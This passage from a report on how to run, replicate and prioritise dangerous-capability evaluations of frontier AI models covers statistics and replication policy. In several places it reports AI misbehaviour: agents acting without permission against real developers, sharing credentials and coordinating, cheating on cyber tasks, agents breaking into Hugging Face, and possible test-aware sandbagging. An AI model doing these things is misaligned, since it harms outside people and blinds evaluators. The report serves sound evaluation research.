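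(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10 runs, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the true success rate is about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is about 31% to 83%. A checkpoint with a true success rate of 45% could easily have produced either result.

Fisher's exact test compares the two counts directly. The two sets of runs had 9 successes in 20 between them. If the checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they claim a difference.

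A high p-value doesn't show that the checkpoints were equally capable. The data are compatible with anything from a 12-percentage-point fall in the success rate to a 60-point rise. An 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60% would require about 42 runs of each checkpoint, by a standard approximation.

AISI had other reasons to call the newer checkpoint stronger. The newer checkpoint finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the April checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, an exact test that combines both networks gives p ≈ 0.07. It is therefore reasonable to guess that the newer checkpoint is stronger, but the completion counts for "The Last Ones" are weak evidence for it.

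Counting completed steps gets more information from each run. AISI found that Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But a model that gets stuck at step 10 rarely reaches the later ones, so ten runs of 32 steps provide far less information than 320 independent observations.

AISI deliberately used a different checkpoint in May, so those runs did not directly replicate the April result. Even if the newer checkpoint had failed all ten times, the earlier one would still have finished three. AISI also ran both sets, so the results don't show what another team would have found.

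Evaluators need far fewer runs when the difference between models is large. AISI's later network, "Zero Energy", has stronger defences and no planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even if it had tried only three times, comparing it with GPT-6.2 Astra would give p ≈ 0.002.

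### What no successes leaves open

A rule-out claim often rests on a count of zero. If the true success rate is r, the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − r)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the highest success rate that still fits the failures reasonably well:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failures | Upper bound on the true success rate |
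| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

AISI gave several older models only five runs of "The Last Ones" at its full budget of 100 million tokens. If a model had failed all five, its true success rate could still have been almost 50%.

The more times an attacker can try, the lower the bound needs to be. A model that succeeds 26% of the time has about a 95% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and a model that succeeds 5% of the time still has about a 40% chance. Attackers on a real network may not get ten tries, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. One genuine success is enough for a rule-in claim, and AISI had three in April.

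Ten runs could have missed the behaviour behind AISI's security incident of July 2026. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models and found that in 10 of the runs an agent had acted without permission against real people and organisations. If every run had the same 8% chance of this, a test of ten runs would have missed it 43% of the time. The chance probably differed between models, since 17 of the 19 recorded actions came from Claude Mythos 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Ten runs of a different model could have missed the behaviour more often.

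These calculations also assume that one run doesn't affect another. iTnews reports that in the July incident, a Mythos 5 agent publicly posted its account credentials so that other agents taking the same test could use them, and later left instructions for coordinating. If agents help each other, nine of ten successes may be copied from the first. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which prevents agents from helping each other in this way.

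Repeating tests of this kind is fairly cheap. A typical Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost about $168 at public prices, and AISI tested the model over four days in November 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Twelve runs of that length fit into four days only if some of them overlap. At the same price, 60 runs would cost about $10,000 and 299 about $50,000. Failed runs could cost more, because a model may keep trying until it exhausts its budget. Even so, these costs are a small fraction of what Active Site spent on its trial with novices.

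Evaluators can also decide how many runs to do as results come in, provided they fix the stopping rule beforehand. A team that stops whenever it likes the current score will tend to stop on one that is favorable by chance. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that keeps running a task until the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since evaluators may be looking for just such a rare success.

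Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, make the related point that one fixed sample size cannot suit every decision. *Knowing When to Stop* reports savings of 57% to 97% for an evaluation with 200 questions, each repeated ten times. The savings will be smaller for expensive tests, because a test with only ten runs has few to cut.

### More runs, more tasks or more teams

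A thousand runs of "The Last Ones" would give a very precise success rate for that one network, but evaluators need to test more networks to draw conclusions about networks in general. UK AISI has the same problem with its shorter cyber tasks, because only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so further attempts would add almost nothing. But even if those six are a random sample of long tasks, the result is still compatible with a model that can solve only 61% of such tasks. The six may also be unrepresentative, because AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity.

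Differences between teams' prompts and harnesses are another source of variation, and running more tasks doesn't remove them. If several teams each run an equal share of the tasks and average their scores, the variance of the average is

variance = within/n + between/k

Here n is the total number of tasks and k is the number of teams. "Within" is the variance from task to task for a single team, and "between" is the variance among the scores different teams would get if each could run unlimited tasks. The standard error, the typical size of the error in the average, is the square root of the total.

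Suppose, using invented numbers, that one team's score on 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points, before allowing for differences between teams. "Within" is then 5² × 100 = 2,500. If the standard deviation between teams is 8 points, "between" is 8² = 64.

| Design | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| One team, 100 tasks | 9.4 points |
| One team, 400 tasks | 8.4 points |
| One team, unlimited tasks | 8.0 points |
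| Two teams, 50 tasks each | 7.5 points |
| Four teams, 100 tasks each | 4.7 points |

With these values, a single team that quadruples its work gains only one point of accuracy. Two teams that split 100 tasks get a more accurate result than one team could with any number of tasks. If teams differed by only 1 point, the extra team would hardly matter, so the choice depends on how much scores vary between teams, which evaluators seldom know. This variation is also hard to estimate from a few teams. If four teams' scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5 to 30. The joint exercises by government institutes were a start, but a usable estimate would take many more teams.

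An average is often the wrong summary for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If three teams score a model at 20% and a fourth, with a better harness, gets 50%, the average is 27.5%. But an attacker needs only one method that works, so the developer should take the 50% seriously. The highest of several scores is likely to include some luck, so the fourth team should rerun its method on new tasks before anyone relies on the exact figure.

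Teams may also be measuring different things. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against "fully hardened" ones. In every completed run of AISI's test, the same model broke into a network that AISI also calls hardened. The targets were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but someone who read only one would get a very different idea of what the model can do from someone who read only the other.

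### When every test misses for the same reason

Averaging over teams reduces only the errors that differ from team to team. If all the teams use the same weak method, their results can agree closely and all be wrong.

Suppose that before any testing, experts give a model a 20% chance of having some dangerous capability. An evaluation misses the capability in 30% of models that have it and never reports it in models that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability, and the evaluation would miss it in 60 of them. The other 800 would correctly test negative. The probability that a model has the capability after a negative result is therefore 60/860, or 7.0%.

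A second evaluation whose misses are independent of the first's would miss 30% of the 60 cases the first one missed, or 18. Of the 818 cases with two negative results, 18 (2.2%) would then be misses.

Now suppose that half of the misses have a common cause, such as a token limit that both evaluations use. Both evaluations then miss 30 of the 200 capable models because of the limit. The first also misses 30 of the remaining 170 by chance, a rate of 17.6%. At the same rate, the second misses about 5 of those 30. In total, about 35 of the 835 models with two negative results are capable, or 4.2%.

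In general, after n negative results the probability that the model has the capability is

P = πM / (πM + 1 − π), where M = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

In this formula, π is the prior probability, c is the chance that the common cause hides a capability from every test, and q is the chance that a test misses it for some other reason. In the example, π = 0.2, c = 0.15 and q ≈ 0.176. If the misses are independent, c = 0 and q = 0.3.

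| Negative results | Independent misses | Half of misses share a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 3.6% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 3.6% |

The 30 hidden models remain no matter how many times the evaluators repeat the test, and 30/830 is 3.6%. Most of the possible improvement comes from the first repeat.

A different kind of test can do much more, even if it is worse. Suppose a second evaluation misses the capability half the time, but for reasons unrelated to the first evaluation's misses. It would catch 30 of the 60 models that the first one missed, leaving 30/830, or 3.6%. In this example, repeating the original evaluation forever would achieve the same result.

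The assumption of no false alarms is unrealistic. AISI found that five frontier models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on its cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and a model that gets a flag by cheating may appear to have solved the task. Those are rates per run, not false-alarm rates for a whole evaluation, but a 10% false-alarm rate is a useful illustration. At that rate, the probability that the model has the capability would be 7.7% instead of 7.0% after one negative result, and 64% instead of 100% after one positive result. To check a positive result, reading the transcript of the successful run is usually better than doing another run.

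### Shared limits and shared faults

The clearest evidence of a common cause concerns computing budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. If five teams had each set a limit of 10 million, all five would have reported that no model could do it. About 8% of AISI's shorter cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task they could complete 80% of the time from roughly two hours to 14.

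AISI found that newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low token budget hides more of their ability. The effect doesn't appear in every field. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

Irregular's work supports the cyber finding. AISI and Irregular each ran some of their own private tasks with larger budgets, on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both found that recent models used the larger budgets productively. This result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one test suite, because the teams used different tasks and measured the budget differently. However, they planned the work together, so they may have shared other assumptions.

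A fault shared by every run can also make a model look more capable than it is. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that in Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outer computers. AISI's review had missed the fault, and a 24th successful run would have started with the same advantage. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is fair for elicitation, since better tools or a bigger budget could improve the results, but it is less clearly right for breaking in from outside, which the models largely didn't have to do. AISI plans to test future models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

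### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model hides an ability whenever it recognises a test, every repeat that contains the same clues will miss that ability.

Models can infer a lot from clues in their environment. In April 2026, AISI described putting the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Other evaluations on the same platform may have exposed similar clues, and repeating those evaluations would not have removed them.

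A model that believes it is in a test may attack more freely than it otherwise would, so test awareness can raise a measured rate of harmful behaviour as well as lower it. iTnews reports that Mythos 5's recorded reasoning from the July incident shows it considered whether its surroundings were real and decided that GitHub probably was. It still seems to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise.

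Neither case shows a model failing on purpose. Researchers were already studying that possibility in 2025, and that December AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. But evidence that models can spot a test doesn't show how often spotting it makes an evaluation miss a capability. The assumption that half of all misses share a cause is therefore only an illustration, and the true share probably differs between models and tests.

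### Changing the method

Once a few runs have made luck an unlikely explanation, evaluators usually learn more by changing whatever the runs have in common. If a model gets a low cyber score, they can raise the token budget until the score stops improving. AISI is trying to make this a standard check. Evaluators can then have another team build a different harness, or move the tasks to a platform that doesn't reveal who is running them. Two teams are less independent than they appear if both use AISI's Inspect software with its default settings.

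Fine-tuning can help with deliberate underperformance because it trains the model directly on the task it may be avoiding. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only where people can supply good examples. Evaluators can train a model on known software flaws, but not on undiscovered kinds of flaw. If a fine-tuned model still fails, the failure is therefore stronger evidence that it lacks a familiar skill than that it lacks a new one.

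A team that changes the budget, the harness and the tasks together can't tell which change affected the score, as with the o3 gap on FrontierMath. A higher score still shows that the lower one was not the model's limit, which may be enough for a release decision. A developer that wants to fix its evaluation for the next model also needs to know the cause, and finding it takes repeated runs under both sets of conditions.

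## Which results should be independently replicated before release?

Outside evaluators can't replicate every dangerous-capability result before every release. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic alone released at least five frontier models and, for each one, made threshold claims about several kinds of harm. Unless developers wait for the evaluators to finish, the evaluators have to choose which results to check.

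### The case for a general rule

In most of machine learning, researchers expect more disclosure for more important claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that developers of frontier models often disclose less for such claims, a pattern they call an evidential inversion. Anyone can rerun a test on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, because the code and test images are public. But when a developer reports that outside experts found its model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons, it usually publishes only a short description of the test, without the protocol.

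Vishwarupe and colleagues assigned the reproducibility ratings behind this comparison themselves, drawing on two surveys of developers' transparency. Legitimate caution also explains part of the pattern, because the tests with the gravest implications tend to involve the most hazardous materials. But the researchers' main point is that a good reason for withholding evidence doesn't make the remaining evidence any stronger. They want people to stop treating the lack of reproducibility as harmless.

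Their rule would apply to claims that a model is safe enough, below a threshold or adequately protected. A bare benchmark score would fall outside it unless the authors used the score to support such a conclusion. For every claim covered, the authors would complete a claim inventory, listing the claim, the materials someone would need to assess it, how openly they can share those materials, and any uncertainty that limited access or weak elicitation creates. A scope statement would add which checkpoint they tested, in what environment, with which tools and graders, and how the test differs from real use. The authors would then place each claim in one of three tiers:

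- **Public:** The authors release the prompts or safe substitutes, the code, the scoring rubric and the checkpoint's identifier, so that others can rerun the test. The claim carries full weight.
- **Controlled:** Publication would be risky, so the authors show the materials to a confidential panel or approved auditors and publish a summary. The claim carries strong but qualified weight.
- **Restricted:** The authors can't share the materials even in confidence, perhaps because they amount to a working test of help with weapons. They may mention the result as background.

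Under this scheme, restricted evidence cannot support a claim that a model is below a threshold or justify releasing the model. Developers could still withhold dangerous materials from the public, but they would have to show them to someone qualified or make a weaker claim.

The paper includes an invented example of the controlled tier. A developer claims, based on 2,400 prompts, that its model gives less than a threshold amount of help with weapons. The panel finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, with three reservations: the AI grader disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample, nobody gave the model agent tools, and nobody tested for evaluation awareness. That seems a lenient verdict on a rule-out claim, since a real attacker can supply tools, and tools can raise a score dramatically, as Project Naptime's did for GPT-4 Turbo. The panel receives instructions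 for accessing the checkpoint but doesn't rerun anything, so this kind of confidential review is closer to an audit than to replication.

Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote their rule for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and explicitly set aside deployment governance. Developers publish most threshold claims in system cards, which no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that laboratories submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS for the legitimacy it confers, but that gives a developer no reason to submit a system card. Applying the rule to releases therefore extends it beyond what they defend. Their reasoning still applies, because outsiders who can't examine the evidence for a release have to trust the developer.

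### The case against

Requiring replication of every important result would delay useful models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, spent 2026 using successive Claude models to find security flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's vulnerability discovery metrics. If replication had delayed that model's release by a month, Firefox users would have waited a month longer for some fixes.

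But developers can bear some delay. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, as a precaution. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* cites a *Financial Times* report that the company's shares were up 8% after the announcement. A one-day rise can have many causes, but investors evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as ruinous. Holding back a finished model probably costs more, because the developer has already paid for the training and could be selling access.

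Skilled evaluators are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose starting with at most five confidential reviews per conference cycle. They estimate that a panel would need 40 to 60 hours to read the evidence for each review, and rerunning the evaluation would take longer.

Sharing the materials is itself risky, because each new copy of the questions, the grading rubric or a helpful-only checkpoint could be stolen. The Forum adds that replication may expose a company's trade secrets or depend on infrastructure the company can't share securely. Limiting replication to a few vetted teams working on the developer's premises would reduce these risks but not remove them.

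Replication is only one way to make a conclusion reliable. Leonelli warns against imposing one standard of reproducibility on every kind of research, and the Forum treats replication as one option alongside methodology review and tests that outsiders design. When evaluators have a fixed budget, paying for a second run may mean giving up a different test that would have found more.

Together these are good reasons not to require that every result be rerun. They are much weaker objections to the original rule, which lets developers choose confidential review and doesn't require new runs. A developer that can't wait for a replication can usually still let three specialists read its transcripts.

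### The two-trial rule for drugs

US drug regulators had a general replication requirement for decades and gradually made it more flexible. A 1962 law required companies to show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug works. Because "investigations" is plural, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally asked for at least two convincing trials.

The agency explained why in guidance it issued in 1998. A single trial may succeed by chance, contain an unnoticed bias, depend on something peculiar to one hospital or investigator, or, rarely, be fraudulent. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, it has a 0.0625% chance of doing so in two, assuming the trials don't share a flaw. The agency warned that an exact repeat could leave the conclusion exposed to any bias in the original design, so it allowed the second trial to differ from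 the first.

The FDA also made exceptions. It could accept one large trial at many hospitals that showed a drug preventing deaths, because giving other patients a placebo just to confirm the result would be unethical. For a rare disease, a company might struggle to find enough patients for a second trial. A 1997 law confirmed that one good trial could be enough when combined with confirmatory evidence, such as results from a closely related use of the drug. In February 2026 the agency's leaders announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default for new drugs. The FDA can still ask for a second trial when the first leaves too much doubt.

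The comparison with AI is limited because the company that makes a drug usually runs or pays for both trials, so the second is not an independent replication in this report's sense. The independent check comes from FDA statisticians, who receive the patients' records and can reanalyse them. AI developers could quickly arrange a similar check by giving an outside evaluator their complete transcripts and scores.

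The other difference is that two successful drug trials support the claim that a drug does something, whereas an AI developer usually wants to show that a model can't do something. Negative claims are hard to establish for drugs too, since even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. Companies and regulators therefore keep looking for rare harms after approval, and can withdraw the drug if they find one. A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

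### Choosing which results to check

*How can we make sound replication decisions?* (Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) treats replication as a decision about how to spend limited money and time. It describes two extreme attitudes to published research. Someone with the "Book of Truths" attitude wants every published claim to be dependable and would spend heavily on direct replication. Someone with the "Book of Conversations" attitude sees papers as an exchange of ideas among specialists and would rather try something new than repeat an old experiment.

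They would favour dependability for a vaccine that billions of people will receive, for example. Unreliable estimates could put an inferior vaccine into mass production, so they think large trials at several sites are worth paying for if the possible harm is serious or common enough. They also suggest prioritising findings that will soon affect the public or policy, especially surprising ones. Threshold claims fit this description well, because a developer may act on one within days.

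Their definition of a sound replication decision, one that agrees with the researcher's values and attitude, is less helpful. By that definition, a developer that cared only about speed would make a sound decision by replicating nothing. A release affects people who had no say in the developer's values, so the criteria have to include harm to them.

Five features of a result should affect its priority. The list is this report's own, though the Forum's advice overlaps with it.

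Independent replication matters most for results that rule out a dangerous capability. If such a result is wrong, it removes a reason for caution, and the mistake may go unnoticed until someone exploits the model. A false finding that the model has the capability makes the developer more cautious than necessary, but the developer has a commercial reason to look for the error.

Results near a threshold deserve more attention because a small error can reverse the conclusion. The Forum says assessors commonly concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. It says targeted confirmation may be enough for models far below a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automated AI research because it was weaker than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. If the Mythos 5 finding is sound, rescoring a few of Sonnet's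 tests probably wouldn't change that conclusion.

A score far below the threshold can be misleading, though, because the test harness may have cut off every attempt early. Evaluators who replicated only results near the threshold would never find such a fault. They should probably spend a small part of their time, perhaps a tenth, replicating randomly chosen results that seem comfortably safe.

Replication also matters more when the release depends on the result. One way to test this is to check whether the conclusion still follows without it. The computational biology tasks that Anthropic dropped from the Mythos Preview card had little effect on its overall assessment, so replicating them would have been a poor use of a biologist's time. Developers sometimes justify releasing a series of models by comparing them with one earlier finding, and an error in that finding affects them all.

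An outside group should replicate a decisive rule-out result before a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't recall the copies once other people have them. If the developer instead serves the model from its own computers and the result turns out to be wrong, it can still tighten its filters, suspend users or withdraw the model. Withdrawal can't erase what a malicious user has already learned, however.

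How standardised an evaluation is mainly affects how its result should be checked. Evaluators can rerun a question set directly, but for expert red-teaming they may do better to rate the recorded conversations independently and then recruit a second group of experts. Standardised evaluations are cheaper to repeat, so a developer with a replication quota would be tempted to choose them. It could then report that outsiders had confirmed nine of its ten results, even though no one had checked the tenth, an expert judgement that decided the release.

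### Acting before anyone has replicated the result

A developer that finds a dangerous capability doesn't need to wait for a second team to replicate the result before adding safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model gave the level of help with weapons that those safeguards were meant to address. Anthropic didn't need to prove that the model was dangerous, and it could have relaxed the safeguards if the concern had turned out to be mistaken.

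False alarms still cause problems, many of them for biologists and security specialists. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most of that model's cybersecurity tasks to an older model, and that organisations whose biological research runs into the safeguards have to apply for access. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology. Anthropic evidently decided that most of the earlier blocks weren't worth the inconvenience.

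Those blocks came from safeguards on a model that Anthropic does think can help with known weapons, so they don't show that its capability finding was wrong. But a false rule-in result would obstruct researchers in the same way, for no benefit. It would do more harm if the developer responded by cancelling a model, or if a government used the result to restrict other companies. A rule-in result with consequences like these deserves checking too, usually by reading the successful attempts, and the developer can keep the safeguards in place during the check.

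Once a developer adds safeguards, the release also depends on the claim that they will stop people from using the model's dangerous capabilities, rather than on the claim that the model is harmless. The claim about safeguards may be wrong too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an 11-month period when Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. After a rule-in result, outside evaluators should therefore usually spend their time testing the safeguards instead of confirming the capability.

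### When a replication is worth its cost

A replication can improve a release decision only if some possible result would change whether the developer releases the model or which safeguards it uses. The developer should therefore say beforehand which results would change its decision. A replication that couldn't change the decision might still improve the next evaluation.

Davis-Stober and colleagues recommend that when two studies cost about the same, researchers choose the one that promises more information. A release decision also requires a comparison between that information and its cost. For a rule-out result, replication is worthwhile if

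w × d × L > (1 − w) × f × A + C

Here *w* is the chance that the rule-out claim is wrong, and *d* is the chance that the replication would reveal the mistake. *L* is the expected loss that the developer could prevent by learning of the mistake before release, minus the cost of the extra safeguards. If the claim is right, *f* is the chance of a false alarm. *A* is the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *C* is the cost of the replication, including any delay.

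In the earlier example, a model still had a 7% chance of having a dangerous capability after one negative result. A repeat that shared half of the original's misses would catch about 40% of the mistakes. Suppose also, with invented figures, that a mistake would cause an expected loss of $500 million, that a false alarm would happen 10% of the time and cost $20 million, and that the replication would cost $12 million, including $10 million for two weeks' delay. The benefit is 0.07 × 0.4 × $500 million, or $14 million. The expected cost of false alarms is 0.93 × 0.1 × $20 million, or about $1.9 million. After subtracting this and the $12 million for the replication, the net gain is only about $0.1 million.

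The table changes one assumption at a time. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Case | Benefit | False alarms | Replication | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 14.0 | 1.9 | 12 | +0.1 |
| A different kind of test catches 50% of mistakes | 17.5 | 1.9 | 12 | +3.6 |
| The replication causes no delay | 14.0 | 1.9 | 2 | +10.1 |
| Open weights raise the loss to $2 billion | 56.0 | 1.9 | 12 | +42.1 |
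| Existing safeguards cut the loss to $100 million | 2.8 | 1.9 | 12 | −11.1 |
| The claim has a 1% chance of being wrong | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12 | −12.0 |

If the developer plans to release the weights openly, a false alarm might cost ten times as much, because the developer would have to withhold them instead of adding a filter. The net gain would still be about $25 million. Avoiding delay also makes a large difference, which is a good reason to start the replication on an early checkpoint, provided somebody later confirms that the final model is similar.

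A positive result from the second team would be more likely to be false than true. Out of 1,000 models like the one in the original example, the replication would give 28 true positives and 93 false positives, so only 23% of positive results would be correct. Adding safeguards would still be the better response, since a 23% chance of preventing a $500 million loss is worth far more than the $20 million at stake if the result is false. The developer could then investigate why the two teams' results differed.

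Nobody knows *L*, which is the obvious weakness of this method. Estimates of the harm from a capable model could easily differ by a factor of ten, enough to reverse most of the answers in the table. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking results than for deciding whether replicating any particular one is worth $12 million. Two results about the same threat have roughly the same *L*, so evaluators can compare how likely each is to be wrong and how likely a second test is to reveal the error. If evaluators' time is the scarcest resource, they should rank replications by net gain per week of work.

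The formula's result also depends on whose losses are counted. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, its own benefit in the original example falls to $1.4 million, and paying for the replication would leave it about $12.5 million worse off. A rational developer would then skip a replication that was barely worthwhile for society. This is probably the best argument for letting someone other than the developer choose which results to replicate.

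### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns meaningfully helping someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, for which rare expert talent is the limiting factor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

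The CB-2 finding for Opus 5.5 relies heavily on the earlier finding for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says it holds its judgement about that model "with some uncertainty". Anthropic had also placed Claude Opus 5 below CB-2 in July.

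This is a rule-out result, it is close to its threshold, and it depends largely on expert judgement. By the criteria above, all three features favour an outside check. However, Anthropic controls access to Opus 5.5 and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1, so the case resembles the table row in which existing safeguards reduce the loss. The argument for delaying Opus 5.5 itself was fairly weak.

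The Mythos 5.1 finding was a better candidate for replication. Anthropic gives vetted users direct access to that model, and other models' results depend on the same list of weaknesses. A second group of specialists could have rated the recorded sessions without knowing Anthropic's conclusion, then tried to overcome the weaknesses with better prompts. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and the firm Frontier Design among the company's external evaluators. The system card's summary cites external testing to support the finding on AI research but mentions none for the weapons finding.

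Outsiders would also need to know which version of the threshold they were testing. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a site that tracks companies' documents, says that Anthropic's threshold used to concern assistance to moderately resourced teams that had expert backing. It now depends on whether a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among its policy changes. The new version looks harder to reach, so two teams with identical evidence might disagree because they used different versions.

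A later system card doesn't resolve the uncertainty. In November 2026 Anthropic again concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model to plan demanding scientific projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report for any model has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the new model still judged novelty badly.

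The blogger agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but asks what score would have changed it. Without knowing that threshold, a second team could repeat the exercise, get a feasibility score of 5, and still not know whether it had contradicted Anthropic. Anthropic could publish the threshold with almost no effort, and doing so would make any later replication much more informative.

### A closer call on AI research

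Another candidate for outside checking is Anthropic's conclusion, in the Mythos 5.2 card, that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic's test was whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. According to thezvi, METR had just estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3.

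The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because METR's estimate refers to a more advanced internal model. But the blogger argues that the two models are close enough in ability to cast doubt on Anthropic's confidence, and an estimate of 1.9 with a range that extends beyond 2 is very close to the threshold. Rerunning coding tasks would do little to settle the question. Anthropic and METR would do better to apply both methods to the same internal records and see where their estimates diverge.

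Release is also too late to replicate this result. A model that speeds up research does so as soon as the developer's own staff start using it, which may be months before customers can. Outside evaluators would need to check the result before staff began using the model widely.

### GPT-6 Astra

Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet its strengthened controls. *Path to Astra*, published that September, named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyberattack requests, and limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

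In August, OpenAI had no rule-out result to replicate. It had said that its evidence wasn't good enough to exclude the danger, and it applied stronger controls for that reason. Waiting for a second team to confirm the danger would have left the model under weaker controls.

Astra later did well in UK AISI's test and less well in Irregular's, which gives some support to OpenAI's caution. A replication might therefore have disagreed with OpenAI about the Critical level. But to justify removing the restrictions, it would have needed to show that Astra was safely below that level, which is harder.

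The public release depended on Astra refusing dangerous requests, so outsiders' time was best spent trying to defeat those refusals. If OpenAI later wanted to lift the restrictions because it had concluded that Astra was below the Critical level, that conclusion would be a rule-out result near a threshold, and fewer safeguards would remain if it were wrong. It should be independently replicated before OpenAI lifts the restrictions.

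## Who can replicate a result, and what can be done when nobody can?

Outside evaluators nearly always depend on the developer, if only for access to the model. A check's independence depends on who chose the tasks, who ran the model, who paid, who saw the raw records and who decided what to publish.

The answers can differ from one job to the next, even for the same evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In summer 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), sets out the terms on which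 they worked.

| Check | Chose the tasks or questions | Ran the model | Paid | Raw records | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI's cyber ranges | AISI | AISI | UK government | AISI's own | AISI publishes its findings |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | METR | No fee | METR's own | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
| METR's pilot with four developers | METR | METR | No fee | METR's own, plus non-public company evidence | Companies approved the use of non-public evidence |
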